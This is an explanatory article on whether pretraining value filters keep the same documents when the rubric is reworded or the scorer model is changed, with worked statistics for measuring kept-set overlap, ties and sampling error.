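# Do value filters keep the same documents when the rubric is reworded or the scorer model is changed?

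## How a value filter works and what can change in it

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually remove duplicates, spam and broken pages, and many also filter documents by what they are about. One such filter, a value filter, scores each document against written instructions about values, ethics or how the document depicts AI. Developers use the score to decide whether to keep the document in the training corpus.

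Developers filter data before training because a model is hard to correct afterward. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, note that it can be difficult to make a trained model forget all harmful information without damaging its other abilities. But a filter depends on choices that could easily have been different, including the exact wording of the instructions and the model that applies them.

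### From a pool of documents to a kept set

A value filter starts with a pool of all the documents left after earlier cleaning. Someone writes a value rubric, a set of instructions that defines a scale and describes what earns each score. A scorer model, usually a large language model, reads the rubric and one document and returns a score.

Large models are too slow and expensive to score a whole corpus this way, so the scorer model usually labels only a sample. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a prompt about harm to label 3 million web pages, then selected 258,000 of them to train and test a smaller model, the student classifier. The student typically isn't given the rubric. It learns from the labelled sample which sorts of text tend to get which score, then scores the entire pool. Even this takes a lot of computing. The student for *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which filters for educational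 quality rather than values, has about 4 billion parameters and needed about 2,300 GPU-hours to score 322 million documents.

The last step applies a cut-off that splits the documents into a kept set and a removed set. A new rubric wording or scorer model can change these sets only by changing the labels used to retrain the student.

Chen and colleagues built a complete pipeline of this kind. It targeted knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the same method can be used to filter for values. They wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what counts as harmful, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag documents that broke it. On synthetic test documents, Claude reached an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) Running Claude over the whole corpus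 would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached 0.94.

Two classifiers with similar test scores, 0.96 and 0.94, were not interchangeable in practice. Filtering with the small one alone reduced the trained model's weapons knowledge, but when Chen and colleagues added the prompted scorer as a second step, the filter slightly increased it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. Because they added a scorer rather than swapping one for another, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect of a swap would be. It is still a good reason not to assume that two scorers with similar test scores will pick the same documents.

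Some newer systems label documents before anyone chooses a filter. The small models in *propella-1* (2026) label each document on 18 properties, including safety, and corpus builders can later combine the labels into any rule they like.

### Removing the worst and keeping the best

Chen and colleagues built a filter that removes the worst-scoring documents, and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) built another around a 0 to 5 harm score. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist instead of a rubric to remove text about AI, and the blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

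Filters that keep only the documents with the best values are much rarer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes "flourishing-aware filters" that can tell politeness from moral depth, but does not build one. The nearest working example is probably the corpus behind *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), which concerns the joint welfare of humans, the biosphere and AI. One model rewrote retrieved scientific papers as prose about decisions, and another checked the results for relevance and polarity (roughly, which way each case points). Cases that failed were left out, and 934 of the 2,653 that passed became training documents. This is a pass-or-fail check on a few thousand papers, which is much simpler and smaller in scale than ranking the web.

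*Edu-QuRating* applied the keep-the-best design at web scale to select for educational quality. It kept the 16.12% of documents that scored above the median on all three of its criteria, which were factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. In this design, the model trains on the small set of documents that meet the filter's criteria, whereas a removing filter discards that set.

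### An example rubric and its paraphrase

The following rubric and its paraphrase are invented. Someone who paraphrases a rubric rewords it but means to ask for the same judgement on the same scale.

| | Original wording | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Score how far the document shows people acting honestly and fairly. Go by what people do, not by how well the author writes or whether the author approves. | Rate the extent to which people in the text behave with honesty and fairness. Base the rating on their behaviour; ignore the quality of the prose and the writer's own opinion. |
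| 0 | Nobody acts honestly or fairly, or the document describes no conduct. | The text contains no honest or fair behaviour, or no behaviour at all. |
| 1 | Honest or fair conduct appears once, in passing. | There is a single brief instance of honest or fair behaviour. |
| 2 | Honest or fair conduct appears more than once, but dishonest or unfair conduct outweighs it. | Honest or fair behaviour recurs, but dishonest or unfair behaviour predominates. |
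| 3 | Honest or fair conduct roughly balances dishonest or unfair conduct. | Honest or fair behaviour and its opposite are present in about equal measure. |
| 4 | Honest and fair conduct clearly outweighs the rest. | Honest and fair behaviour clearly predominates. |
| 5 | Honest and fair conduct runs through the whole document and is its main subject. | Honest and fair behaviour is present from start to finish and is what the text is mainly about. |

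The paraphrase preserves the scale, the order of the levels and both exclusions in the task line, and most readers would call the two versions equivalent. They could still lead to different scores. For example, a long news story about an accountant who reports her employer's fraud might have twelve paragraphs on the fraud and two on her. The fraud may not "outweigh" her honesty, since she risked her job and stopped it, but it does "predominate" by number of paragraphs. The story could get a 3 under one wording and a 2 under the other, and with a cut-off at 3 that difference decides whether it stays in the corpus. Whether differences this small affect real scorer models has to be tested.

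### Which changes are under study

One change is to replace the rubric's original wording with the paraphrase, keeping the scorer model, the documents and the cut-off rule the same. The other is to keep the wording the same and score with a different language model.

Changing the scorer model can alter results even when the rubric's wording stays the same. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats this as an open problem for written principles that models use to compare two responses, where models given the same text may disagree about which response a principle favours or whether it applies at all. The example rubric could produce both kinds of disagreement because it refers to "people", and one model might count the characters in a novel, or a company, as people while another would not.

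Other changes look similar and need keeping apart from these:

- **A different question.** If the new rubric also rewards kindness, or scores the author's attitude where the old one scored conduct, a different kept set is what the change was for. Chen and colleagues tried a second constitution that focused on another aspect of weapons knowledge. That was a new question, and it can't serve as a test of paraphrase.
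- **The same scorer run twice.** Language models often choose their output partly at random, so one model with one rubric may score a document 3 today and 2 tomorrow. The agreement between two such runs is the repeat baseline. Without it, ordinary noise can pass for an effect of wording.
- **A reworded document.** According to the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the decision of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, an educational-quality filter, for about 7% of them. Here the rubric and the scorer stood still and the text moved.

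### Why a stable kept set matters

Describing a corpus as "filtered for good values" suggests that values explain its contents. If replacing a word in the rubric with a synonym would have changed a third of the documents, then the description omits the rubric's wording, which mattered about as much as the values did.

The problem is worse for outsiders. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering, and that recent reports describe it only in general terms. A general description might be enough to rebuild roughly the same corpus, but only if the result hardly depends on the rubric's wording or the scorer model.

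Any rubric about values leaves room for judgement, so some disagreement seems acceptable. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two people independently decided whether to remove each of 500 web sentences, and they agreed on 85% of them. The sample deliberately over-represented hard cases. Nobody should expect a filter to be perfectly stable on documents about which reasonable people differ. The worry is about documents that switch between being kept and removed for no reason anyone would defend. A stable filter is also not necessarily a good one, since it could make the same mistakes every time.

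### Young's proposal: one constitution, many scorers

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes a scheme in which the scorer changes by design. It starts with a corpus C₀, a fixed constitution φ and a fixed threshold τ. The developer trains a model M₀ on C₀, has M₀ score every document for harm against φ, and drops those that score τ or more. A new model trained on what remains then filters it again, and so on:

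Cₙ₊₁ = { d in Cₙ : Score(Mₙ, d, φ) < τ }

Young proves that this process must stop, because each pass can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. It stops at a corpus C* from which the model trained on C* would remove nothing. The proof does not depend on how good the filter is, so even an erratic series of scorers would converge, and the proof does not show which documents end up in C*.

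Young also shows that if every pass removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful content, a share of (1 − p)ⁿ is left after n passes. If M₁ gave the same verdicts as M₀, the second pass would remove nothing, so later passes have an effect only to the extent that successive scorers' verdicts differ. It matters whether those differences are improvements or drift, because removed documents are never restored. If each pass also wrongly removed 2% of the remaining acceptable documents, ten passes would lose about 18% of them.

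Young acknowledges the risk that models may interpret a fixed constitution differently as their training data changes, and includes a table in which the same document is kept with a score of 0.4 under M₀ but removed with a score of 0.6 under M₁. The scores are illustrative, and Young ran no experiment. The paper's open questions include "How sensitive is C* to constitution choice?" and whether the end point is unique. The scheme is plausible, though, since Young cites a report that Meta used its Llama 2 model to filter training data for Llama 3.

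### How much direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have changed only the wording of a value rubric, or only its scorer model, and then counted how many documents both versions of the filter kept. The closest measurements come from comparisons of ready-made harm filters.

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three toxicity classifiers over Common Crawl sentences that mention named people. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, Profanity Check 2,155 and a FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity Check also caught 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, and FastText caught 77% of them. But Profanity Check caught only 35.8% of what FastText flagged, so the two shared about 950 of the roughly 3,850 sentences that at least one of them flagged. That overlap is low, but none of the three classifiers works from a written rubric, and they detect different things (FastText,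 for instance, looks for hate speech), so the result can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the question.

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues also covered three guardrail models of about 8 billion parameters each, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text while a system is in use. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama-Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama-Guard and Qwen3Guard. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in their developers' lists of harms. On sentences that none of the audit's pretraining filters had flagged, 69% of Llama-Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity.

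Comparisons that change only the wording or only the model exist for educational-quality filters and for language models that judge other models' answers. It is uncertain how well their results carry over to value filters. "Honest" and "fair" may well leave a scorer more room for interpretation than "educational" does.

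## Setting the cut-off and measuring how far two kept sets agree

Two scorings of the same pool can put the documents in nearly the same order and still keep quite different sets once there is a cut-off. Studies of filters often report how well the orders agree, but the corpus depends on which documents clear the cut-off. In the example below, the rank correlation is 0.94, but only half of the documents kept by either scoring are kept by both.

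### Ten documents, scored twice

Suppose someone trains one student classifier on labels from the original honesty rubric and another on labels from its paraphrase. The table gives invented scores from both students for ten documents, numbered in order of their scores under the original wording. The filter keeps the top three.

| Document | Score, original wording | Rank | Score, paraphrase | Rank |
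| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 4.8 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| D2 | 4.1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D3 | 3.9 | 3 | 4.2 | 2 |
| D4 | 3.6 | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| D5 | 2.9 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| D6 | 2.4 | 6 | 2.7 | 5 |
| D7 | 1.8 | 7 | 1.6 | 7 |
| D8 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.9 | 9 |
| D9 | 0.7 | 9 | 1.1 | 8 |
| D10 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |

The original wording keeps D1, D2 and D3, while the paraphrase keeps D1, D3 and D4.

### Agreement in order

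Spearman's coefficient compares ranks. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, describes it as a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise together (+1) or one falls as the other rises (−1), with 0 for no such tendency. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a document's two ranks and n is the number of documents. In the example, D2 moves two places and six other documents move one place each. That makes Σd² = 4 + 6 = 10, and ρ = 1 − 60/990 = 0.94.

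Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares pairs of documents instead. It is the number of pairs that both scorings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Ten documents make 45 pairs. Four of these (D2 with D3, D2 with D4, D5 with D6, D8 with D9) are in opposite orders under the two wordings, so τ = (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, here 91%.

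Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's on the same data. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) compare classifiers that rate French web pages for their quality as training data. A classifier trained on six Romance languages had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with a French-only classifier, but a Kendall correlation of 0.72. Comparing one study's Spearman correlation with another's Kendall correlation could therefore suggest a difference in agreement that doesn't exist.

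Neither coefficient accounts for the cut-off. If a filter keeps 10% of a pool, about 81% of all pairs consist of two discarded documents, and their relative order doesn't affect the corpus. Two scorings can correlate highly largely because they rank low-scoring documents similarly. The overlap between kept sets at a given correlation therefore depends partly on the keep rate.

### Agreement in what the filter keeps

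When both kept sets are the same size, the simplest measure of agreement is the overlap share, O, which is the fraction of one set that is also in the other. In the example, O = 2/3 because the sets share two of their three documents.

The Jaccard index, J, divides the documents in both sets by the documents in either set. D1 and D3 are in both sets and D1 to D4 are in at least one, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. For sets of equal size, J follows from O. If each set holds m documents, they share Om of them. Adding the two sets together counts the shared documents twice, so the number of distinct documents is 2m − Om. Dividing gives

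J = Om / (2m − Om) = O / (2 − O)

J is lower than O unless the sets are identical or share no documents. An overlap share of 0.9 gives a Jaccard index of 0.82, so a reader who confused the two would misjudge the filter's stability.

Both measures count agreement that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it. Kappa looks at the keep-or-remove decision on every document and compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate expected if the two scorings decided independently at the same keep rates, p_e:

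κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The two wordings agree on eight of the ten documents. Both keep D1 and D3, and both remove D5 to D10. Two filters that each picked three documents at random would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of documents on average, so κ = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A shorter formula works when both scorings have the same keep rate k. Two random kept sets would share k² of the pool, and since each set is k of the pool, chance alone gives O = k. For kappa, the scorings disagree on k(1 − O) of the pool in each direction, so p_o = 1 − 2k(1 − O). Chance agreement is k² + (1 − k)², which equals 1 − 2k(1 − k). Putting both into the definition and cancelling 2k leaves

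κ = (O − k) / (1 − k)

With O = 2/3 and k = 0.3 this again gives 0.52. The keep rate matters a lot when the filter is lenient:

| Overlap share O | Jaccard index J | κ at 1% kept | κ at 10% kept | κ at 50% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Keep rates vary widely in practice. Turki and colleagues kept 10% and 15% of the French data, but got their best Arabic results when they kept 56% of the data, as Arabic has less text available. An overlap share of 0.6 would be well above chance for the 10% filter (κ = 0.56) but barely above it for the 56% filter (κ = 0.09).

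Statisticians have worked through the same problem in feature selection, where an algorithm chooses which measurements a predictive model will use. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) found at least 15 measures of whether an algorithm picks the same features each time, and tested them against five requirements. The Jaccard index met all of them except correction for chance. Measures without that correction rose as the sets got larger, even when the algorithm picked features at random. Nogueira and colleagues instead propose a measure that handles any number of sets at once, so it could compare ten paraphrases as easily as two. For two sets of equal size, it reduces to (O − k)/(1 − k).

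This quantity is also called Kuncheva's index. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives it in terms of counts as (rn − m²)/(m(n − m)), for two sets of m items from a pool of n, with r items in common. Dividing top and bottom by mn gives the formula above.

The conventional labels for how good a kappa is suit filters badly. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which anything above 0.75 is excellent. At a keep rate of 10%, a kappa of 0.75 means an overlap share of 0.775, so rewording the rubric would change more than a fifth of the kept documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the documents are for. Nogueira and colleagues also warn that researchers with many measures to choose from are tempted to report whichever one makes their method look most stable, which is a good reason to pick the measure before running the test.

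### Weighting the top of the list

The overlap share depends on where the cut-off falls, sometimes erratically. In the example it is 1 if the filter keeps one document, 1/2 if it keeps two, 2/3 for three and 1 again for four. Rank-biased overlap averages these values over all depths, with more weight on the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some members in common. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, write it as

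RBO = ((1 − p)/p) Σ A_d pᵈ

where A_d is the overlap share among the top d documents, the sum runs over every depth d from 1 upwards, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline. If the lists are taken to agree fully beyond the tenth document, the example gives 0.91 with p = 0.9 and 0.83 with p = 0.5. The lower value of p puts more weight on the disagreement at depth 2.

This weighting is usually wrong for a plain filter. Training uses the best document in the kept set about as often as the one that barely got in, so losing either one should count about the same. The weighting is also awkward for large kept sets because the average depth is 1/(1 − p), which is only 10 when p = 0.9. A kept set of a million documents would need p = 0.999999 to put the average depth at the cut-off.

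Rank-biased overlap is more useful when nobody has fixed the cut-off yet, or when developers repeat the best documents more often than the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of the second kind, in which fine-grained quality tiers get different sampling weights. Its developers therefore need a classifier that ranks documents reliably across its whole range, and they test for this with Spearman's coefficient. But if the sampling weights are already known, it is more direct to count each document as many times as the model will see it and compute the overlap from those counts.

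### Fixed and percentile thresholds

So far both scorings have kept the same number of documents, but a fixed score threshold doesn't guarantee that. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) kept Portuguese documents with an educational or science-and-technology score above 2.5, which left about 10 billion of the corpus's 120 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that models read as units). A scorer that gave slightly higher scores would have kept more documents at the same threshold.

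The Jaccard index can't reach 1 when the two kept sets differ in size. Suppose one wording keeps 8% of the pool and the other keeps 16%. Even if both rank every document in the same order, the smaller set sits inside the larger one, and J = 8/16 = 0.5. The maximum kappa in this case is 0.63. A low value on either measure could mean that the wordings rank documents differently, or only that one is stricter.

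Among the toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier compared, Perspective API flagged 459 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155. The Jaccard index for these two sets is only about 0.19, but with sets of those sizes it could not have been higher than 0.21, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difference in strictness. When sets differ in size, it is clearer to report both the share of the smaller set that is in the larger (90% here) and the share of the larger set that is in the smaller (about 19%).

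A percentile threshold removes the problem by keeping a chosen share of the pool whatever the scores are. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) defines its filters this way, keeping the top fraction k of documents by classifier score. Turki and colleagues show why this can be necessary. They trained a classifier on Nordic languages only and ran it on French text, where its 90th percentile was 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded nearly everything. Yet the classifier ranked French documents much as one trained only on French did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88, and its top 10% made a usable corpus.

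Two kept sets of equal size can still contain different mixes of documents. Ostendorff ran several English-trained classifiers on a multilingual crawl and took the median score for each host, roughly a website. The classifier from the DCLM corpus project gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005. A quality classifier from another project, Nemotron-CC, scored English hosts higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English ones. Taking the top 10% of the whole pool by each classifier's scores would probably give two corpora with very different mixes of languages. Setting the percentile cut-off separately for each language would remove that source of disagreement.

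Percentile thresholds are better for testing whether a new wording reorders documents, and experiments with JQL, a multilingual educational-quality filter, support using them to compare scorer models too. But if a developer's rule is to keep everything that scores 3 or more, a paraphrase could double the size of the corpus, and a test at equal keep rates would not show it. A developer with a fixed rule should therefore run the comparison both ways, using the fixed score to see how the corpus would change and equal keep rates to see how much of the change is due to reordering.

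With a percentile cut-off, whether a document is kept also depends on the rest of the pool. Adding a million pages of spam lowers the score needed to get into the top 10%, so unchanged documents that previously missed the cut-off are now kept.

### Ties on an integer scale

Percentile thresholds are imprecise when the scores are whole numbers. On a scale from 0 to 5, millions of documents share each score, so a cut-off between two scores rarely keeps exactly the target share.

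Suppose that 4% of the pool scores 4 or more, 8% scores 3, and the target is 10%. The filter keeps every document with a 4 or a 5 and fills the remaining 6% from those that scored 3. If it picks these at random, each document with a 3 has a 75% chance of getting in. If the filter runs again on the same scores and only the random draw changes, a document with a 3 gets in both times with probability 0.75² = 0.5625, so the two draws share 0.5625 × 8% = 4.5% of the pool. With the 4% that always gets in, the two kept sets have 8.5% of the pool in common, which gives an overlap share of 85% and a Jaccard index of 0.74.

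In general, if a share a of the pool scores above the tied block and f is the fraction of the block that gets in, the expected overlap share with identical scores is

O = (a + f(k − a)) / k

This is a special case of a formula in Corsi and Urbano, who give every document in a tied block partial credit, equal to the number of places left divided by the size of the block. With two scorings, each document has two credits, and the expected overlap is the sum of their products over all documents, divided by the total number of places. This gives the average over all possible random draws in one step, so a test need not rely on a single draw.

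Breaking ties by document ID, or using the same random seed for both scorings, can make the two kept sets agree more than the scores alone would. Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by ID inflates similarity, because tied documents come out in the same order in both lists. They studied search engines in an annual evaluation called TREC, where 26% of the documents were tied. If the real pipeline always breaks ties by ID, the two corpora would share those documents, so the extra agreement is a correct measure of overlap. But it is no evidence that the two wordings rank documents alike, because it comes from the IDs.

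For a safety filter in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3 8B score 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a dataset for fine-tuning (training that follows pretraining), on a harm scale from 0 to 5, using the rubric from Maini and colleagues. They then removed the worst-scoring 20%. Because the cut-off could fall within a block of tied examples, they broke ties with a random draw from a fixed seed, so that file order would not decide which examples were removed.

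This seems sensible, but the random draw may have chosen most of the removed examples. Seven subsets of the data, including mathematics, code, tables and scientific text, each lost between 15.4% and 15.7% of their examples. Reddy and colleagues take the flat rates across the mathematics subsets as a sign that the judge looks only at surface content. Another possible explanation is that nearly all these examples scored 0, the cut-off fell among the zeros, and the draw removed the same fraction of zeros from each subset. If so, only about 5% of the dataset scored above 0, and the rest of the 20% was picked at random. With the same scores but a different seed, the removed set would then have shared only about 38% of its documents with the original one. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how many examples got each score, but anyone comparing filters should check whether the cut-off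 falls among tied scores.

One way around the problem is to move the target to a boundary between scores, keeping 4% or 12% instead of 10%. This works for a single scoring, but another scoring will usually have its boundaries at different shares. Averaging several runs of the scorer model gives finer scores with fewer ties. A student classifier that returns decimals also avoids most ties, although the order of documents that the scorer model rated equally then comes from the student alone.

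Ties also affect correlation coefficients. Kendall's τ-a is the average over all random ways of breaking ties, while τ-b corrects for the information that ties remove. Suppose for simplicity that the top 4% of the pool above all score 4 and the bottom 88% all score 2. Comparing this scoring with itself gives τ-b = 1 but τ-a = 0.22, because 78% of pairs are tied. Corsi and Urbano recommend the a-type for comparing a ranking with a reference and the b-type when neither ranking is the reference, as is usual with two wordings of a rubric.

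### Judging a removal filter by what it removes

Most value-related filters so far remove a small share of bad documents and keep everything else, which makes agreement between their kept sets almost meaningless. Suppose two filters each remove 5% of the pool, with no removed documents in common. Both keep the other 90%, and every document is in at least one kept set, so J = 0.90. The overlap share is 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. The filters would look very stable by either measure, even though they never agree that a document is harmful.

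If each filter removes a share r of the pool and their removed sets have an overlap share R, then the overlap share of the kept sets is

O = 1 − r(1 − R) / (1 − r)

If two filters each remove 5% of documents (r = 0.05), the share of one kept set that also appears in the other ranges only from 0.947, when they remove none of the same documents, to 1, when they remove exactly the same ones. At a removal rate of 9.30%, the share flagged by the blocklist of Tice and colleagues, two filters that removed none of the same documents would still leave kept sets with a Jaccard index of 0.81.

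The overlap of the removed sets is the figure to report here. It also reflects what the developer cares about, since a document that only one filter removes is one the other would have let the model train on. For filters that keep only the best 1%, the kept sets are the ones to compare, because two such filters could keep entirely different documents while their removed sets had a Jaccard index of 0.98. The general rule is to measure the overlap of the smaller sets. Kappa is the same whichever sets are used, and in the example of the two 5% filters it is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

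Two filters can remove similar shares of a dataset without removing the same documents. Reddy and colleagues compared their language-model judge with a filter based on how each document would change the model in training. In WildGuardMix, a subset of Tulu 3, the judge removed 44.3% of the documents and the other filter removed 41.0%. Because these shares add up to less than 100%, the two filters might not have removed any of the same documents.

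### Counting documents or tokens

Developers often describe corpora in tokens, as *Curió-Edu 7B* does, because training cost depends on tokens. Measuring agreement in tokens gives long documents more weight. In the ten-document example, suppose that D1 has 500 tokens, D3 has 700, D4 has 800, and D2, a court judgment, has 8,000. The paraphrase replaces only one of the three kept documents, swapping D2 for D4. The two that stay hold just 13% of the tokens in the original kept set and 60% of those in the paraphrase's much smaller set. The Jaccard index is 0.12 by tokens, compared with 0.5 by documents.

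Counting documents shows how often the filter's decisions change, while counting tokens shows how much of the training text changes. The two measures will differ most if the rewording affects long documents differently from short ones. For example, the word "predominates" in a rubric might affect the decision on a long news story with one honest character. A test should probably report both measures and state whether the keep rate is a share of documents or of tokens, because two sets with the same number of documents can have very different numbers of tokens.

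### How many documents a test needs

Because of the cost of scoring, a test has to estimate the overlap from a sample. The number that matters is how many sampled documents clear the cut-off. If n of them do, the 95% margin of error on the overlap share is roughly

±1.96 √(O(1 − O)/n)

For a true overlap share of 0.7, that gives:

| Documents scored | Kept at 1% | Margin | Kept at 10% | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
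| 1,000 | 10 | ±0.28 | 100 | ±0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | ±0.09 | 1,000 | ±0.03 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | ±0.03 | 10,000 | ±0.01 |

For a filter that keeps 1%, a reasonably precise estimate of how far the two kept sets agree needs about 100,000 documents scored under both wordings. Rank correlation needs far fewer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* computes Spearman's coefficient on roughly 100 held-out documents. If the result were 0.9, the 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to 0.93, which is good enough for comparing classifiers. That sample is too small to measure agreement between kept sets at a 1% cut-off, because each set would contain only one document.

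These margins assume independent documents, but web pages from one site tend to resemble each other. Ostendorff scored 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts, nearly six per host, and found that 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts. If disagreements between two wordings clustered by host about as strongly as the scores do, a sample with six pages per host would need roughly 3.5 times as many documents as an independent sample to reach the same precision. The disagreements may well cluster less, but nobody seems to have measured this.

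The test needs fewer scored documents if it samples more heavily from those likely to clear the cut-off. The developers of the Beam model sampled in a similar way to collect training labels for their classifier. They drew several hundred thousand documents from a pool of 522 million, with chances that depended on format, topic and a rough score from an older classifier. An overlap test that samples this way would have to weight each document by the inverse of its chance of selection. Leaving out low-scoring documents altogether would make the overlap look better than it is, because some of them might score well under the new wording.

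### Putting an interval around the estimate

The bootstrap gives an interval without relying on a formula. It works as follows:

1. Draw documents from the sample at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Keep each document's two scores together.
2. Set both percentile cut-offs again on the new sample and compute the overlap share.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

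If the sample has several pages per host, the first step should draw whole hosts instead of single documents. The test should also compute the repeat baseline on each resample. Using the same resampled documents for both comparisons directly gives an interval for how much lower the overlap is for a reworded rubric than for the same rubric run twice.

*Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* compares three other ways to turn resamples into an interval for measures of agreement between two classifications. The comparison draws 1,000 samples from each of many simulated populations and counts how often each method's interval contains the true value. The same check is easy to run for kept sets, and is worth running when only a few dozen documents pass the cut-off.

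A different bootstrap, which tests only whether two sets overlap more than chance would explain, is less useful here. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, used it to test whether two species live in the same places. They resampled each species' record separately, which breaks any link between the two and gives the distribution of the Jaccard index under chance alone. For two filters that each keep 10% of documents, the index expected by chance is about 0.053. By their large-sample formula, any value above 0.056 would be statistically significant with 100,000 documents. Two wordings of one rubric will nearly always pass this test, so passing is no evidence of stability.

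All these intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of documents. The choice of wording adds uncertainty too, since any paraphrase is one of many that someone could have written. The intervals of Nogueira and colleagues cover this second kind. They treat the pool as fixed and the selected sets as the sample, and become more accurate as the number of sets grows. A test on a million documents can estimate the overlap for one paraphrase almost exactly, but the overlap for another paraphrase could still fall far outside that test's interval.

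## Why correlated scores can keep different documents

In the ten-document example, the two scorings had a rank correlation of 0.94 but an overlap share of only two thirds. Ten documents are too few to prove much, but a standard statistical model predicts the overlap in a large pool for any correlation and keep rate. With a correlation of 0.9, two scorings should share about 69% of their kept documents if each keeps the top 10%, and about 54% if each keeps the top 1%.

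### Two scores as a pair of normal variables

Let X be a document's score under the original wording and Y its score under the paraphrase, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume that X and Y are jointly normal with correlation r. Each score then follows a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud that gets thinner as r approaches 1.

Both filters keep a share k of the pool, so both use the cut-off t that a share k of a bell curve lies above (1.28 for the top 10%, 2.33 for the top 1%). The overlap share is the chance that a document above the cut-off on one score is also above it on the other:

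O = P(Y > t | X > t) = P(X > t and Y > t) / k

The numerator is a standard quantity. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) uses it for the probability that a job applicant clears the cutoffs on both a screening score and a later hiring score.

To calculate it, take a document whose first score is x. Under the model, its second score is normal with mean rx and standard deviation √(1 − r²), so it clears the cut-off with probability Φ((rx − t)/√(1 − r²)), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. Averaging this over all documents with x above t gives

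O = (1/k) ∫ₜ^∞ φ(x) Φ((rx − t)/√(1 − r²)) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. When each filter keeps half the pool, t is 0 and the integral simplifies to O = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Other keep rates need a computer. The results are:

| Correlation r | O, half kept | O, 10% kept | O, 1% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
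| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The last row is probably the most surprising. A correlation of 0.99 would normally pass for perfect agreement, yet a filter that keeps 10% would still replace a tenth of its documents. The reason is that for high correlations the replaced share is roughly proportional to the square root of 1 − r:

1 − O ≈ c √(1 − r), with c = φ(t)/(k√π)

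The constant c is 0.45 when the filter keeps half the pool, 0.99 when it keeps 10% and 1.50 when it keeps 1%. For correlations of 0.9 and above, this shortcut is within two percentage points of the exact values in the table. At a keep rate of 10%, the share of kept documents that are replaced is about the square root of 1 − r. Halving the number of replaced documents requires cutting 1 − r to a quarter of its value, for example by raising the correlation from 0.96 to 0.99.

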